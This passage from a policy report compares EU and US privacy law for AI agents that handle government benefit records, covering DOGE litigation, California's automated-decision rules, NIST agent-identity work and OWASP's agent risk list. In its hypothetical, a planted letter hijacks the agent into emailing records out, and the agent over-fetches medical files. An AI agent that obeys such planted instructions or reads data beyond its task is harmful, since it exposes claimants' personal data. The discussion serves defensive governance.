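The nine judges who cancelled the Social Security injunction in the same judgment gave different reasons. Three reasoned that the plaintiffs could still win damages or an order to destroy the data later. Judge Wilkinson, joined by three colleagues, gave most weight to the Supreme Court's 2025 decision to suspend the injunction.

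The argument about damages looks weak in practice. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the Privacy Act's damages do not cover mental distress. If the wrong person only reads someone's file, the person it describes may have no financial loss to prove and so may recover nothing.

Twelve days after that judgment, the Fourth Circuit declined to rehear the three-agency case (Harrison, 2026, *4th Circ. Won't Rehear Spat Over DOGE's Agency Data Access*). The order blocking access at those agencies therefore remains cancelled, although the court has rejected much of its earlier reasoning for cancelling it.

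Neither case has produced a final ruling on whether the access broke the Privacy Act. The plaintiffs' best result came in 2025, when King wrote for a divided court that DOGE had shown "no need for such access" to the Social Security data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions*. MeriTalk reports that the injunction had limited staff access, required the data to be anonymised, and required training and vetting for those who handled it. An office could set similar conditions for an agent, but no court has yet ordered that.

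### California's rules for companies

The California privacy agency's rules on risk assessments and automated decisions took effect on January 1, 2026. They apply to businesses above certain thresholds, not to government offices. A business must assess the risks before it sells personal data, handles sensitive data or uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people. For activities already under way when the rules took effect, it has until the end of 2027.

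From January 1, 2027, a business that uses such technology for a significant decision, such as one about a loan, a home or a job, must tell people beforehand and explain the technology's role if they ask. In many cases it must also let them opt out.

The rules on automated decisions apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so a company whose staff properly review an agent's recommendations can avoid them. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal credit-reporting and banking laws already cover, so the rules will affect a retailer's customer data warehouse more than a credit bureau's files.

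### Standards from NIST and OWASP

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to show how organisations can apply existing standards to the identity and permissions of AI agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). These standards include OAuth, the system of access tokens that Drift and many other products use. The aim is to give each agent its own identity, link it to the person it works for, and record what it did.

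The proposal consists mostly of questions, two of which match problems that recur in tests and research. Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user is entitled to the combined answer. NIST has asked the public for ideas about this second problem, cumulative disclosure. The initial project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would offer little protection against an intruder's agent.

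Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* listed bad habits that emerged from the comments. People give agents their own passwords, leave long-lasting keys in ordinary files, and grant far more access than a task needs. It also warned against asking people for approval too often. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens, which address the kind of theft that Drift's customers suffered. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

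No finished guide for agents has followed yet. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the public's comments and still invites more. (The "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page uses for AI.)

In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, published its 2026 list of the ten main risks of AI agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines the first risk, "agent goal hijack", as malicious content changing what an agent is trying to do. The third, "identity and privilege abuse", occurs when agents reuse, escalate or leak credentials or access they have inherited.

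OWASP (2025) describes its list of ten risks as a response to incidents and cites EchoLeak as an example of the first. That makes the record sound worse than it is, because EchoLeak had no known victims. The list is still a reasonable inventory for an office about to connect an agent, but it has no separate entry for permitted queries that together disclose personal data. An office that worked through all ten risks could miss that one.

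### The benefits office under both systems

The table follows the benefits agent through six events. The US column treats the office as a federal agency.

| Event | EU rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| The office connects the agent to housing, disability and child benefit records | It needs a compatible purpose or a law, and an impact assessment because of the health data | Employees may see records they need. The matching rules mostly exempt an agency's own records. A privacy assessment may be due |
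| The agent fetches 312 full records to count them | Probably breaks minimisation | No clear limit if the caseworker may see those records |
| The agent sends records to an outside company's model | The office needs a contract that binds the company | The Privacy Act can bind contractors that run a records system for the agency |
| The agent recommends ending a benefit | Article 22 applies if nobody truly reviews it. AI Act duties start in December 2027 | The claimant gets notice and a hearing. Data matched with another agency's needs independent checking |
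| A planted letter makes the agent email records out | The office notifies the regulator within 72 hours, and claimants if the risk is high | The office must follow federal security rules, and tell Congress within seven days if the incident is major |
| Two allowed totals reveal one household's benefit | The figure is personal data, but the duty to report a breach is unclear | Probably silent |

The EU rules apply mostly before the agent starts and while it reads data, while the US rules apply more when a decision is made. The Constitution requires the hearing in the fourth row, under a 1970 Supreme Court ruling on welfare payments, so the requirement applies however the office reached its conclusion.

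If the office belonged to a US state, most of the Privacy Act would not apply. Its matching rules would still apply when the office compared its records with a federal agency's to check eligibility for a federal benefit. Otherwise, claimants would depend on state law and the rules of each benefit programme.

The last row is uncertain in Europe because the GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security, and no security measure has failed when a caseworker asks two permitted questions. A regulator could instead treat the disclosure as a failure of minimisation or design, since the office let the agent answer both. In the US, the Privacy Act protects records about individuals, and a street total is not such a record.

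Neither the GDPR nor the Privacy Act specifies which kind of account the office must use. Delegated access is a good way to meet the GDPR's minimisation rule and the Privacy Act's test of need, but an office could argue that a service account with strict limits also meets them.

### Is existing law enough?

One view is that the law is adequate and the failures come from ignoring it. The AEPD's travel example supports this, because an office can mostly work out what to allow an agent by asking what it would allow a human assistant to do. On security, NIST's August post similarly describes many of the agents' problems as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". The Social Security episode also fits this view, because staff shared data through a service the agency hadn't approved, and a rule about agents would not obviously have stopped people who were already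 breaking the rules.

The opposing view is that legislators had human readers in mind. PPC Land writes that agents create privacy risks that existing compliance frameworks were not designed to handle. The matching rules show the difficulty most clearly, because Congress wrote them for a planned project with an agreement, a board and an end date. An agent connected to both the benefits store and another agency's wage records might compare the two just because a caseworker asked which clients had undeclared income. The 1988 Act would very likely require an agreement for that comparison, but staff might not realise that the agent had compared the records.

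Purpose limitation has the same problem, because an agent chooses its steps after the office has stated its purpose. The Privacy Act's exception for employees who need a record raises a different question, because an agent isn't an employee. If the law treats the agent as the caseworker's tool, the caseworker's need has to justify every record the agent reads, including thousands that no person will look at. If the law counts only what the agent shows, the 312 medical files in its working text fall outside the Act.

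The first view is stronger for the most damaging failures. An office that took data minimisation seriously would not run an agent on an account that can read the whole store, and that restriction would limit the harm from a stolen key, a planted letter or a mistaken name. But enforcement mostly comes late. Breach notices go out after the loss, and the AEPD counted an average of four notices for every Spanish citizen in 2025. The US plaintiffs waited more than a year to learn whether they could sue.

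The second view is right about two narrower gaps. Neither EU nor US law deals directly with cumulative disclosure, and the matching rules work only if someone notices that a match is about to happen. Legislators could address both without a separate statute on agents. They could require an organisation to block any join across agencies' records that no agreement covers, and to keep each user's query history long enough for an auditor to check what the answers revealed together. The query history would also be a sensitive store, so the minimisation rule would have to apply to it.
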